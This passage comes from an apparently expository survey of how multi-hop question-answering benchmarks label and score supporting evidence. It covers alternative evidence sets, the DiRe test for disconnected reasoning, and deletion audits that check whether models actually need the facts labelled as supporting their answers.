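The obvious way to find alternative evidence sets is to ask several annotators and keep all their answers, as the fact-checking dataset FEVER and some of its successors do. Li and colleagues concluded from these datasets that one minimal set is enough to verify a claim in practice, that people are good at finding one such set but struggle to find them all, and that different annotators propose different sets.

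According to Li and colleagues, developers who use FEVER and similar datasets usually merge a claim's evidence sets into a union and train on that. In the Austen example, the union is {e1, e2, e3}, which is sufficient but no longer minimal. Li and colleagues measured how much a union adds by asking Google's PaLM 2 to reconstruct claims from their evidence. The unions averaged 72 words and the smallest human-marked sets averaged 37, but the reconstructions were almost equally close to the original claims (ROUGE-L of 0.267 and 0.259), so nearly half the text in the unions added very little.

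A majority vote causes the opposite problem. In *MiniVer-V*, Chen, Kong and Cai (2026) asked three annotators to choose a compact, sufficient set of evidence for each of 195 short videos, and kept only the pieces that at least two chose. Suppose a fourth statement about Austen's birth, e4, could replace e1 or e3, and the annotators choose {e1, e2}, {e2, e3} and {e2, e4}. All three sets are sufficient, but the vote leaves only {e2}, which isn't enough to support the claim. With enough annotators who spread their choices evenly, a vote like this tends to keep the necessary facts but not a sufficient set.

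A better method is to keep the sets separate and compare a model's list with whichever is closest. Shan, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *EviBench*, do this for questions about products in shopping livestreams, where a model must cite the images, video, speech or text it used. If $\mathcal{G}$ is the collection of accepted sets and $N$ is the set the model names, the score is

$$F_1(N) = \max_{G \in \mathcal{G}} \frac{2\,|N \cap G|}{|N| + |G|}.$$

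With a single accepted set, the score is ordinary supporting-fact F1. In one example, the accepted set is an image and a table of product parameters, and a model that cites only the image scores 2/3.

Here is how five possible lists for the Austen claim would score under each method:

| Facts the model names | Do they support the claim? | One labelled set, {e1, e2} | Union, {e1, e2, e3} | Best match, {e1, e2} or {e2, e3} |
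|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1, e2 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| e2, e3 | Yes | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| e1, e3 | No | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| e1, e2, e3 | Yes, with one to spare | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| e2 | No | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

With one labelled set, a model that names only e2 scores higher than one that names the complete justification {e2, e3}. The union gives {e2, e3} and {e1, e3} the same score, although {e1, e3} leaves out who wrote *Emma*. Taking the best match corrects both errors and gives full marks only to the two minimal sets. It still gives e2 alone two-thirds credit, because F1 measures overlap and not whether the named facts are sufficient.

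Li and colleagues also use a best match, but with $F_{0.5}$, a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision:

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,PR}{0.25\,P + R}$$

They chose it to penalize padding. On the Austen claim, it gives 0.71 to the list of all three statements and 0.83 to e2 alone, so the insufficient list now scores higher than the sufficient one. An evaluator who cares whether the facts support the answer should report how often the model names a complete set, alongside any measure of overlap. Li and colleagues report how often a predicted set exactly matches a reference set.

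### Recording alternatives with "and" and "or"

Listing every accepted set soon becomes repetitive. If an answer depends on three things and the text states each in four places, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 minimal sets. A shorter record lists what the reader needs to know and, for each item, the statements that would supply it. For the Austen claim, the record is (e1 or e3) and e2.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Complement*, apply this idea to coding agents. Their benchmark, SERBench, has 500 test cases, each of which captures an agent partway through fixing a problem in a real software project. Experts listed the requirements for the agent's next decision and the pieces of code that would meet each one. Let $A_j$ be the acceptable pieces for requirement $j$, and $q_j$ the number needed. A set $P$ is complete when

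$$|P \cap A_j| \geq q_j \quad \text{for every } j.$$

When $q_j = 1$, any one piece is enough. In one example, the agent needs code for error handling and for logging, and each requirement has two files that would meet it. If all four files are different, there are four minimal sets. SERBench derives these sets from the requirements and also lists them, and 124 of the 500 cases have more than one.

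Under this rule, {e2, e3} is complete and {e1, e3} is not, a distinction that overlap scores blur. But a retriever can return up to eight pieces of code, including unnecessary ones, and still get full marks if they cover the requirements, so the score measures whether the retrieved set is sufficient, not whether it is minimal.

A list of requirements works best when one statement can replace another. If an answer follows from either {a, b} or {c, d}, the list needs four requirements: (a or c), (a or d), (b or c) and (b or d). A reader wouldn't recognise any of these as a step. A model that names only a and c meets three of the four but has neither complete argument, so partial credit would be misleading. For questions like this, a plain list of the complete sets is clearer.

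Two experts reviewed every SERBench test case, and a third settled their disagreements. Two more experts then independently checked 80 cases and accepted 77. To test whether the requirements affected model performance, Feng and colleagues replaced one required piece of code with something else in 52 repair decisions. Two language models' precision in identifying the code to change fell by 11 to 12 points. This drop supports the requirements the experts listed, but the test can't show whether they missed an alternative.

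### What a complete list would take

To check whether a labelled set is the only one, you have to list every minimal set in the context. Li and colleagues give a procedure for finding them. A model first judges whether each statement supports the claim fully, partly or not at all. The procedure then combines the partly supporting statements into pairs, tests those, and moves on to larger groups. It never extends a group that already gives full support, because the added statements would be redundant.

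The search stops at the first size that works, so it finds only the smallest sets. If the Austen text also included the sentence "The author of *Emma* was born in Hampshire", the search would return that sentence alone and never reach {e1, e2}. Both sets are minimal in the sense used here, since no statement can be removed from either. With {e1, e2} missing from the list, the new sentence would look necessary, although no statement is. To list every minimal set, the search has to continue past the first size that works.

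On 268 claims about biomedical research, the procedure's top choice exactly matched a human-marked set 59% of the time, compared with 24% when PaLM 2 had to name a set directly. On 528 claims from Wikipedia, the rates were 64% and 46%. Li and colleagues caution that these figures measure agreement with annotators, who tend to mark extra sentences for context and rarely find every valid set. Some sets counted as errors may therefore be correct.

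Generated worlds don't need annotators. ProntoQA's example about Fae the cat has eight statements and one rule of inference, so a program could test all 255 non-empty subsets and confirm that only one is minimal. A generator could also add the statements "Fae is a hunter" and "every hunter is a carnivore", which give a second way to show that Fae is a carnivore. Only "every carnivore is not herbivorous" would then belong to both minimal sets, so it would be the only necessary fact. An evaluator could vary the number of routes and measure how often scoring against a single labelled set penalizes a correct justification.

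Natural text rarely allows this. A context of 40 sentences has about a trillion subsets, and even limiting the search to sets of three sentences or fewer leaves 10,700. Ruling out hopeless combinations early shortens the search, but a model or a person still has to judge each remaining one, and the Malfunkshun question shows how much that judgement depends on the standard used. A judge that tested all 10,700 sets and wrongly accepted 1% of the insufficient ones would add about a hundred false sets to a list that might have two or three true ones.

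## Can a model find the right facts without connecting them?

When a question has only one minimal set, a model that correctly names exactly those facts may still have found each one separately, without using one to look for the next. In 2019 two groups tested how well models could do this on HotpotQA by building ones that could not combine paragraphs or sentences.

### Reading one paragraph or sentence at a time

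In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) adapted BERT, a language model, to read the question with each of the ten paragraphs separately. For each paragraph, the model outputs an answer and a score for how likely the paragraph is to contain no answer. Its final answer is the one from the paragraph with the lowest "no answer" score. The model reached an answer F1 of 67.1, compared with 58.3 for HotpotQA's own baseline and 69.8 for the best system on the leaderboard at the time.

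One question asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve in the Congo protects. A model is meant to read the paragraph on the reserve, which mentions bonobos, and then find the old name, "pygmy chimpanzee", in the paragraph on bonobos. But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a model can find the name there without using the paragraph on the reserve.

People can do this too. Min and colleagues gave graduate students 200 bridge questions without one of the two labelled paragraphs, leaving the one that contained the answer. The students scored 82.1, against 87.4 for a different group who saw all ten paragraphs. Min and colleagues then sorted 100 bridge questions by what made a single step enough:

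| Type of question | Share |
|---|---|
| Needs both paragraphs | 27% |
| Needs one, because no distractor offers a rival answer of the right kind | 35% |
| Needs one, because part of the question is redundant | 26% |
| Has only one step to begin with | 8% |
| Has a wrong or ambiguous answer label | 4% |

Comparison questions were harder to answer from one paragraph. On questions such as whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first, the one-paragraph model did little better than chance.

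*Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning* (Chen and Durrett, 2019) tests a model that scores each sentence against the question without seeing the others. A choice counts as correct if the sentence contains the answer. The model was correct on 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for random choice, and on 66.1% of questions in WikiHop, an earlier multi-hop dataset. One HotpotQA question asks where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The sentence "The Oberoi Group is a hotel company with its head office in Delhi" shares so many words with the question that a model can pick it without learning how the family and the company are related. Finding the right sentence is easier than giving the answer, so these percentages aren't comparable with F1 scores.

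Both results show that a model with no way to connect facts can do well on HotpotQA, but they don't show whether models that could connect facts were taking the same shortcuts.

### Paragraphs that block the shortcut

Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, tested ordinary models by adding paragraphs that make the shortcut lead to a wrong answer. They had found such a shortcut in 26 of 50 bridge questions. One example involves the singer Sachin Warrier, who used to work for Tata Consultancy Services, and the city where that company has its headquarters, Mumbai. Their program builds a fake paragraph in three steps:

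1. It copies the paragraph that contains the answer and changes the answer, here from Mumbai to Delhi.
2. It replaces the company's name with the title of an unrelated article, here "Valencia Street Circuit", so that the fake no longer contradicts the true answer.
3. It swaps the fake in for a distractor, and also adds a real paragraph that mentions the borrowed title. Otherwise a model could learn to spot fakes by their unconnected titles.

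A model that looks for any company with a headquarters now has two candidates, while a model that starts from Warrier still has one. Jiang and Bansal read 50 of the altered examples and found no fake that contradicted the real answer.

They ran the test on HotpotQA's baseline and on a two-step model of their own, which attends to a different part of the question at each step and learns to predict the bridge entity. These are exact-match scores for answers:

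| Model | Ordinary test | Fakes added | Fakes added, after training on fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, without supporting-fact labels | 42.3 | 26.7 | 37.7 |
| Baseline, with supporting-fact labels | 43.1 | 34.0 | 44.7 |
| Two-step model, without supporting-fact labels | 47.7 | 34.7 | 40.7 |
| Two-step model, with supporting-fact labels | 46.4 | 32.3 | 46.9 |

The baseline's score fell by more than a third. Training it on the labels cut the drop from about 16 points to 9, which is stronger evidence that label training helps than the two-point gain Yang and colleagues saw on the ordinary test. The labels did not reduce the two-step model's drop until its training also included fakes, perhaps because learning the bridge entity had already taught it much the same thing.

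Distractors that defeat every shortcut are hard to design. Min and colleagues chose the paragraphs most likely to mislead their one-paragraph model, and its F1 fell from 67.1 to 46.8. After they retrained it on paragraphs chosen the same way, its F1 rose to 60.1, although it still couldn't connect facts across paragraphs.

### The DiRe test

Adversarial paragraphs show that a model takes shortcuts, but not how much of its score could come from them. *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test that uses the supporting-fact labels to measure this for any model. DiRe is short for disconnected reasoning, in which a model handles each supporting fact separately and merges the results.

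Their example asks which country became independent when the Cold War started. One labelled fact gives the start of the Cold War as 1947, and the other reports that India became independent in 1947. A distractor mentions a different war that began in 1950. A model that connects the facts would take the year from one and use it to pick the other. The test checks whether the model can manage without doing so:

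1. Split the labelled facts into two parts. With two facts, the only split puts one in each part.
2. Delete the Cold War fact and run the model. It finds the only statement about a country gaining independence, answers "India" and names that statement.
3. Put the Cold War fact back, delete the India fact and run the model again. It names the Cold War fact and makes a poor guess at the answer.
4. Merge the two outputs by a rule that involves no reasoning. Keep whichever answer the model was more confident about, and take every fact named in either run.

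The merged output gives "India" as the answer and includes both labelled facts, so it would get full marks. But neither run had both facts, so neither could have used one to find the other.

In notation, let the runs return answers $a_1$ and $a_2$ with confidence $s(a_1)$ and $s(a_2)$, and name the sets of facts $G_1$ and $G_2$. The merged output is

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a \in \{a_1, a_2\}} s(a), \qquad \hat{G} = G_1 \cup G_2.$$

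The test scores $\hat{a}$ and $\hat{G}$ against the labels in the usual way. There are $2^{n-1} - 1$ ways to split $n$ labelled facts into two non-empty parts. For example, three facts A, B and C give three splits: A against BC, B against AC, and C against AB. Each split takes two runs, and the question's score is the best over all the splits. The test has to try every split because a model might connect A with B but pick up C on its own, which only the split of C against AB would reveal.

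Finally, each question gets the lower of its ordinary and merged scores, so a model earns no credit here for a question it originally failed. Subtracting the result from the ordinary score leaves the part of that score that the model couldn't reach with split contexts.

Trivedi and colleagues applied the test to XLNet, a language model from 2019. Its answer F1 on HotpotQA was 71.9, and disconnected reasoning could account for all but 17.5 points of that. An older, much simpler recurrent network scored about 60, with about as many points left unexplained. By this measure, XLNet's advantage came almost entirely from being better at answering without connecting facts. These scores are now out of date, but the method and the finding about the benchmark still matter.

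As a check, Trivedi and colleagues ran an XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time and so can't connect paragraphs. It scored 67.4 on the ordinary test and, as expected, almost the same on the split contexts, so the test catches a model that never connects paragraphs. But a model that gets the right answer from a split context may still have used the missing fact when it had the whole text. The 17.5 points that they attribute to XLNet's reasoning over several facts are therefore closer to a minimum. That figure could also be too high if the unfamiliar contexts confused the model, although training XLNet briefly on a few of them changed the results very little.

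They also used the test to measure the benchmark itself, by training XLNet on the split contexts so that it could learn whatever shortcuts HotpotQA allows. It scored 59.8 for answers, 91.2 for naming the labelled paragraphs and 75.7 for naming the labelled sentences. The same kind of model scored 83.9 on sentences when it trained and ran on whole contexts. So a model can get most of a good supporting-fact score on HotpotQA without ever seeing the labelled paragraphs together, which seriously weakens the view that a correct list of facts explains an answer.

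The test also depends on accurate labels. Trivedi and colleagues split the labelled paragraphs instead of the labelled sentences because they found the sentence labels too noisy for constructing their contexts.

### Recognising that a fact is missing

If a model never uses the Cold War fact to find the India fact, deleting it won't affect how the model treats the India fact. It will name the next best match, the war that began in 1950, and carry on. A model that connects the facts should notice that 1950 and 1947 don't agree. Trivedi and colleagues based their remedy on this difference. They replace each question that has two labelled facts with three versions:

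- the context without the first fact, which the model should judge insufficient;
- the context without the second fact, which it should also judge insufficient;
- the context without a randomly chosen distractor, which is still sufficient, and which the model should answer as usual.

The third version omits a distractor so that the length of the text doesn't reveal the answer. A model that misjudges any of the three versions gets zero for the question. A question with three labelled facts has seven versions.

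When XLNet was trained on split contexts from this harder benchmark, its answer score fell from 59.8 to 40.7. The one-paragraph model's score fell from 67.4 to 44.1. The requirement to get three answers right doesn't explain the fall, because XLNet's score barely changed when it had to answer three sufficient versions of each question. On answers and supporting sentences together, models could still score 36 points through disconnected reasoning with this remedy, compared with 47 with Jiang and Bansal's fake paragraphs and 33 with both.

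A model can still do well by checking for each fact separately, without connecting them. The one-paragraph model counts the paragraphs that look relevant and classifies the context as sufficient if there are two.

The remedy also assumes that a context without a labelled fact is insufficient. Trivedi and colleagues had crowd workers check 115 distractors, and only two could replace a labelled paragraph. Since each question has eight distractors, that rate implies that about 13% of questions have at least one replacement. Meng and colleagues later put the share with redundant routes at 38%. If the higher figure is right, the benchmark penalises many models for correctly judging a context sufficient. Mo and colleagues found that labelled paragraphs in MuSiQue can also have substitutes, since other passages answered some of its sub-questions.

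MuSiQue's makers used the same idea to pair each question with an unanswerable twin. In the twin's context, the answer to one of the sub-questions doesn't appear in any paragraph. One researcher judged whether 50 sampled questions were answerable and agreed with the label on 45. MuSiQue's filters against skippable steps also lowered its DiRe scores before its makers added any twins. Trivedi and colleagues trained the same type of model on the split contexts of three benchmarks, with 20,000 training questions from each:

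| Benchmark | Answer F1, split contexts | Paragraph F1, split contexts |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 68.8 | 93.0 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 63.4 | 98.5 |
| MuSiQue | 37.8 | 63.4 |

On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a model can identify nearly all the labelled paragraphs without connecting them. A high support score on MuSiQue is better evidence that a model has connected the paragraphs, although it can still get well over half of the available points without doing so.

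### Training models to connect facts

Later researchers tried to reduce disconnected reasoning by changing the training. In *Counterfactual Multihop QA*, Guo, Gong and Lai (2022) had a model make three predictions for each training example: one from the whole context, one from a single paragraph surrounded by paragraphs from other questions, and one from the original context with that paragraph partly scrambled. The training compares the sum of the three with the right answer. The predictions from the two altered inputs should account for whatever the model can predict from one part of the evidence alone, so that the first prediction reflects what requires both parts.

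*Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* instead introduces SeqGraph, a model with the links between paragraphs built in as a graph. Like the earlier Path-FiD, SeqGraph writes the supporting facts before the answer, whereas the original FiD writes only the answer. The split scores in the table show how well each model did on DiRe's contexts, so lower is better.

| Model | Answer F1, ordinary | Answer F1, split | Sentence F1, ordinary | Sentence F1, split |
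|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 74.2 | 47.5 | 83.8 | 64.1 |
| BERT, counterfactual training | 74.0 | 45.5 | 82.8 | 54.6 |
| XLNet | 76.2 | 50.3 | 86.6 | 64.8 |
| XLNet, counterfactual training | 75.9 | 49.8 | 86.6 | 63.6 |
| FiD | 79.4 | 53.5 | – | – |
| Path-FiD | 79.0 | 48.8 | 86.9 | 49.7 |
| SeqGraph | 81.6 | 45.7 | 88.3 | 45.3 |

Counterfactual training lowered BERT's split score for sentences by nearly 10 points with little loss in its ordinary scores, but it hardly affected XLNet. For DFGN, which also uses a graph, the split score for answers rose from 44.5 to 48.3. The gains from FiD to SeqGraph are more consistent. Path-FiD answers about as well as FiD while depending less on shortcuts, which suggests that having to name facts on the way to the answer helps somewhat. Still, every system in the table could reach more than half of its ordinary answer score without being given the labelled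 facts together.

A lower split score doesn't prove that a model connects the facts either. Training can make a model worse at handling incomplete contexts, which would lower the score even if the model handled complete contexts exactly as before.

### Tests on newer models

*FactCG* (2025), which presents a method for training fact-checking models, includes a test modelled on DiRe. The test uses claims from WiCE, a dataset that records several minimal sets of evidence sentences for each claim. It deletes sentences so that every recorded set loses at least one. A fact-checker passes if it accepts the claim with the full document and rejects it after the deletion. Because every recorded set is now incomplete, the remaining text should not support the claim unless the annotators missed some evidence.

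Between 18% and 54% of the correct acceptances turned into rejections after the deletion, depending on the model. In the remaining cases, the fact-checker still accepted a claim that the document no longer supported. The 54% belongs to the version of FactCG built on RoBERTa. Its rate is higher than that of the rival built on RoBERTa because it accepted only about 45% of the claims to begin with, compared with about 71% for the rival. Both models passed the test, meaning they accepted a claim and then rejected it after the deletion, on 24.4% of all claims. With the other two base models, FactCG passed more often than the rival, at 33.9% against 26.5% and 32.3% against 28.9%.

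These are small classifiers, and a claim that scores just below the acceptance threshold counts the same as one that scores far below it. Unlike DiRe, the test never merges two runs. Neither does the Behavioral Necessity Rate, a measure for chat models of how often deleting a labelled fact makes a right answer wrong.

Models can also use shortcuts to recognise a missing fact. In *ChainCheck*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) examined tests that ask a model to tell a complete set of passages from a broken one. When they broke MuSiQue chains by removing a step's passage, a simple classifier reached an AUC of 0.922 using only surface features such as length and shared words. AUC here is the share of pairs in which the classifier rates the complete set above the broken one, so guessing would score 0.5. The classifier didn't have to follow the chain, because a set without a supporting passage looks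 less relevant to the question. Trivedi and colleagues' remedy controls for length but not relevance, so it may have the same weakness.

Changing a name instead of deleting a passage removes that clue but leaves another. In the Oberoi question, an evaluator could change "The Oberoi Group" in the second passage to a made-up "Marlow Group". The passages would no longer show where the Oberoi family's company has its head office, but the odd name might give the edit away. Han and colleagues therefore add a version with the same edit in both passages:

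| Version | First passage | Second passage | Does the answer follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The family runs the Oberoi Group | The Oberoi Group is based in Delhi | Yes |
| Broken | The family runs the Oberoi Group | The Marlow Group is based in Delhi | No |
| Edited but intact | The family runs the Marlow Group | The Marlow Group is based in Delhi | Yes |

A model that follows the chain should rate the third version above the second. A model that detects edits will rate the first above the third. On 2,214 such sets from HotpotQA, a program that judged only how natural each passage looked, without following the chain, distinguished originals from broken versions with an AUC of 0.997.

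Han and colleagues built seven systems from Qwen3.8-27B, a language model, and trained them to separate original from broken MuSiQue sets. All seven responded more to the edit than to the break in the chain. The same model without this training, asked only whether the passages were enough, responded more to the break. In a new test on 2,276 HotpotQA sets, the difference between the untrained model's responses to the break and to the edit was too small to tell from zero, and five of six trained systems again responded mainly to edits. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, most of the trained systems responded more to the break. Han and colleagues conclude that none of their measurements establishes that a model reasons over several steps, and their results don't show that it can't.

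### Facts the model already knows

Trivedi and colleagues point out that DiRe counts some good reasoning as disconnected. Suppose a model knows that the Cold War began in 1947, and the text mentions several countries that became independent in different years. If the Cold War fact is removed from the text, the model can still recall the year and use it to pick India, which became independent that year. The model has connected a fact from memory with one from the text, but DiRe counts its reasoning as disconnected because it answered correctly from half the evidence.

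This is a much larger worry for current models than it was for a model of 2019. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini answers about a third of HotpotQA questions with no passages. A high DiRe score for a current model could therefore come from a shortcut in the text, from connecting the text with a remembered fact, or from remembering the whole answer. Only the second is the reasoning the question was meant to test. Memory can also let a model skip the steps rather than supply a missing one. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of how language models reason in several steps, describes models that store a direct link from the first item in a chain to the last. In one study it covers, removing such shortcuts cut performance by a factor of almost three.

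Trivedi and colleagues expect their remedy to reduce the problem, because a model that connects facts has an advantage in judging whether the context is sufficient. But a model that already knows the answer must still call an insufficient text insufficient, and it may misunderstand what the evaluator wants. Using invented names avoids this. When Han and colleagues used made-up names for the connecting item, the untrained Qwen model was no longer sensitive to edits, which is consistent with it having reacted to conflicts with what it knew about the real items.

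### Filters that judge one passage at a time

Many systems that search for text before answering check each passage separately against the question and discard those that don't seem to support an answer. Kumar (2026), in *Verification Without Sufficiency*, found that this doesn't work well, though it should if shortcuts were available everywhere. Kumar turned each question into a statement, such as "a person directed *Inception*", and had a model estimate whether a single passage implies it. The filter's AUC, the chance that it ranks a labelled passage above a distractor, was 0.643 on HotpotQA, 0.523 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 0.560 on MuSiQue, compared with 0.927 on SQuAD, where one passage is enough.

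One question asks what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The passage on the film names the actress, Shirley Temple, and the passage on Temple gives her position. A filter that processes one passage at a time finds the first more easily than the second, because the question names the film but not Temple. On 543 questions of this kind, the AUC was 0.695 for the first passage and 0.605 for the second. On comparison questions, which name both subjects, the passage with the answer was not the harder one to find.

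With a small language model writing the answers, the filter lowered exact match by 13.4 points on HotpotQA, 6.2 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 11.2 on MuSiQue's two-step questions, compared with no filter. It kept an average of 1.2 passages out of five, so it usually discarded something the model needed.

These results seem to conflict with Trivedi and colleagues' finding that XLNet identified the labelled paragraphs from split contexts with an F1 score of 91.2%. The difference is probably that XLNet had trained on tens of thousands of HotpotQA questions and could learn what a second paragraph tends to look like, whereas Kumar's filter had never trained on the benchmark. Min and colleagues used the same *Kiss and Tell* question as an example of weak distractors, since only one actress in the ten paragraphs held a government position. A trained model can learn to look for her, but a general-purpose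 filter that checks whether Temple's passage alone supports the whole question could reasonably reject it.

To fix the filter, Kumar gave it MuSiQue's sub-questions instead of the original question. With the earlier answers filled in, a later sub-question names the right subject. AUC for finding the paragraph behind a later step rose from 0.546 with the original question to 0.840 with the sub-question. When a language model wrote the sub-question after reading the top search result, AUC was 0.637. Almost all of the gain from 0.546 to 0.637 came from questions where the top result was a labelled passage. On the other questions, AUC was 0.546, no better than with the original question.

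## What it shows when the answer survives the loss of a labelled fact

Deleting a labelled fact and asking the question again is the most direct way to test whether a model needed that fact. If naming the right facts explains an answer, deleting one of them should usually change the answer. But many answers should stay the same if the labels only record how one person justified them, because the model may have reached them another way.

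Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*, ran this test on three language models from 2026. They scored each deletion separately, whereas the DiRe test merges the outputs of two runs. They call a fact conceptually necessary when the rest of the text contains no path to the answer, which is how the sections above use "necessary". A fact is behaviorally necessary for a model when the model answers correctly with it and wrongly without it.

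A fact can be conceptually necessary for an answer without being necessary for a particular model to produce it, and vice versa. A model that remembers Namibia's presidents can lose a conceptually necessary paragraph and still answer. Another model might fail after losing a paragraph even though a distractor repeats its content, because the model overlooked the distractor.

### Deleting one fact at a time

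The audit has three steps:

1. A model answers each question with the full context.
2. The researchers delete one labelled fact, ask again, restore the fact and move on to the next. In MuSiQue, a deletion removes a whole labelled paragraph. In HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, it removes all the labelled sentences from one article.
3. As a control, they delete a similar amount of background text and ask again, since a model may change its answer whenever the text changes.

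The Behavioral Necessity Rate (BNR) counts only the questions that the model answered correctly in step 1. Let $\mathcal{I}^+$ be those questions and $H_i$ the labelled facts of question $i$. Let $D_{ih}$ be 1 if the model still answers question $i$ correctly without fact $h$, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\text{BNR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}^+|} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}^+} \frac{1}{|H_i|} \sum_{h \in H_i} (1 - D_{ih}).$$

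Suppose a model correctly answers two questions, one with two labelled facts and the other with four, and for each question only one of the single-fact deletions makes the answer wrong. BNR averages the two questions' rates, 1/2 and 1/4, to get 0.375. Pooling all six deletions would give 2/6, or 0.333. Averaging within each question first keeps questions with more labelled facts from counting for more. BNR is cruder than ERASER's comprehensiveness score, which measures any fall in the model's confidence, because it registers only a change from right to wrong.

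The table gives averages for DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max, in percent. The accuracy columns cover all questions, including those a model got wrong with the full context.

| Benchmark | Questions | Accuracy, full context | Accuracy, one labelled fact deleted | Accuracy, background deleted | BNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 790 | 87.4 | 65.4 | 87.3 | 27.4 |
| HotpotQA | 300 | 81.2 | 69.7 | 81.5 | 16.6 |
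| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 300 | 88.6 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 17.0 |

Deleting background text barely changed accuracy, so the models reacted specifically to the labelled facts. But when a labelled fact was deleted, a right answer stayed right about 73% of the time on MuSiQue and about 83% on the other two benchmarks. The three models were within five points of each other on every benchmark.

Redundant labels only partly explain why answers survive the loss of a labelled fact. Meng and colleagues found a second way to reach the answer in 38% of HotpotQA's questions. Even if deletions never broke the answers to those questions and always broke the rest, BNR would still be 62%.

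Reading only the paragraph that contains the answer doesn't explain the low BNR either. In a sample of 700 HotpotQA questions, Kumar found 502 with the answer in exactly one labelled paragraph. A model that read only that paragraph would fail after one of the two deletions on each of these questions, which alone would put BNR at about 36%. The measured BNR is less than half that, so models often kept their answers after the sentences stating them were deleted. They presumably found the answer in the rest of the paragraph or in a distractor, remembered it, or guessed.

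### Where a surviving answer comes from

Take the earlier question of who succeeded the first President of Namibia, whose two labelled paragraphs identify Sam Nujoma and his successor, Hifikepunye Pohamba. A model could still answer "Pohamba" after a deletion for any of these reasons:

| Source of the answer | In the Namibia question | Run that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Recall from training | The model already knows who the second president was | Ask the question with no text |
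| Unlabelled evidence | A distractor about an election calls Pohamba the second president | Make the same deletion in a context that holds only the labelled paragraphs |
| Surface cue | Pohamba is the only person in the text who succeeded anybody | Add a paragraph about another successor, then delete the fact again |
| Lucky guess | The text names a few politicians and the model picks one | Repeat the deletion several times and let the model decline to answer |

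### Recall from training

Recall is the easiest of these to measure, and it varies widely between models. In *Hi-Q*, Kim, Park and Han (2026) gave two OpenAI models only the question. *Scaling Multi-Hop Training Data via Graph-Constrained Path Selection* (2026) gives scores for an open model from Alibaba. The figures are exact-match percentages.

| Model | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
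| Qwen3-32B-Base | 3.1 | 12.4 (bridge questions only) | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.1 | 29.4 | 23.1 |
| GPT-5 | 25.0 | – | – |

GPT-5 recalls nearly twice as many MuSiQue answers as GPT-4o-mini, and newer models may recall more. Even if the models in the audit recalled 25% of the answers, recall could account for at most about 29% of the questions they got right with the full context, well below the 73% of deletions that left the answer intact. The comparison is rough because the models differ and exact-match scoring counts some correct answers as wrong when their form is unexpected.

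A run without text also misses partial recall, where a model remembers only the fact that the evaluator deleted. Kim and colleagues report that GPT-5 often supplied connecting names that their system had never retrieved. An evaluator could detect this by asking the deleted step on its own ("Who was the first President of Namibia?"), which is easy with MuSiQue because it stores the sub-questions.

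Some benchmark makers filter out questions that models can answer from memory. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark for the memory of AI agents, tested three models on all 1,604 questions without any documents. The models were instructed to decline if they weren't confident, which reduces lucky guesses, and the filter flagged a question when at least two models answered it correctly. This misses questions that only one of the models can answer, and a later model may be able to answer questions that none of the three could. *NOVELHOPQA* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from old novels, also tested models with irrelevant passages in place of the right ones. This removes the evidence while keeping the prompt looking normal, and most of the models' answers were wrong.

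Recall seems to matter less for small models. Lei and Liu (2026), in *SELD*, tested four open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. They found 751 cases in which the model's answer stayed the same after a deletion removed the only mention of the answer or of a connecting name. The model could answer the question correctly without any text in only 87 of these. But they counted unchanged answers even when they were wrong. A model that repeated a wrong answer from a false memory would not be among the 87, so that number understates the influence of memory.

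### Other evidence, cues and guesses

*XHotpotQA* defines a test that takes unlabelled evidence out of the picture. Let $\mathcal{S}^*$ be the labelled set, $E_h$ the labelled facts for step $h$, and $M(q, S)$ the model's answer to question $q$ from the set of facts $S$. Then

$$N_h = \mathbf{1}[M(q, \mathcal{S}^*) = a] - \mathbf{1}[M(q, \mathcal{S}^* \setminus E_h) = a].$$

The value is 1 if the deletion makes a right answer wrong, 0 if it changes nothing and −1 if the model is right only after the deletion. BNR uses the full context, so a distractor can make up for the deleted fact. This test has no distractors, so an answer that survives must come from memory, the remaining labelled facts or a guess. If a model's answers survive far less often here than in the full context, the distractors were probably helping it.

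MuSiQue's unanswerable twins offer similar evidence, because the answer to one of the sub-questions appears nowhere in the twin's context. Of the questions that Lei and Liu's models answered correctly from the normal context, the models gave the same answer with the twin for only 18% to 22%. In the audit by Tao and colleagues, 73% of answers survived the loss of a labelled fact. Much of the gap may arise because the twins contain no substitute passage for the missing step, but Lei and Liu's small models also store less factual knowledge. Running the audit's three models on the twins would separate these explanations.

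Deleting facts one at a time can also make a model look less dependent on the text than it is. In the *Emma* example, two statements place Jane Austen's birth in Hampshire, so a model that relies entirely on the text can still answer after either one is deleted. *CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and the much smaller Qwen-3 8B on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA and found that removing both supporting passages did far more harm than removing either one. If the models had needed both passages, removing one would already have broken most answers, and removing the second would have done little further harm. This suggests that one passage was often enough, perhaps with some help from memory.

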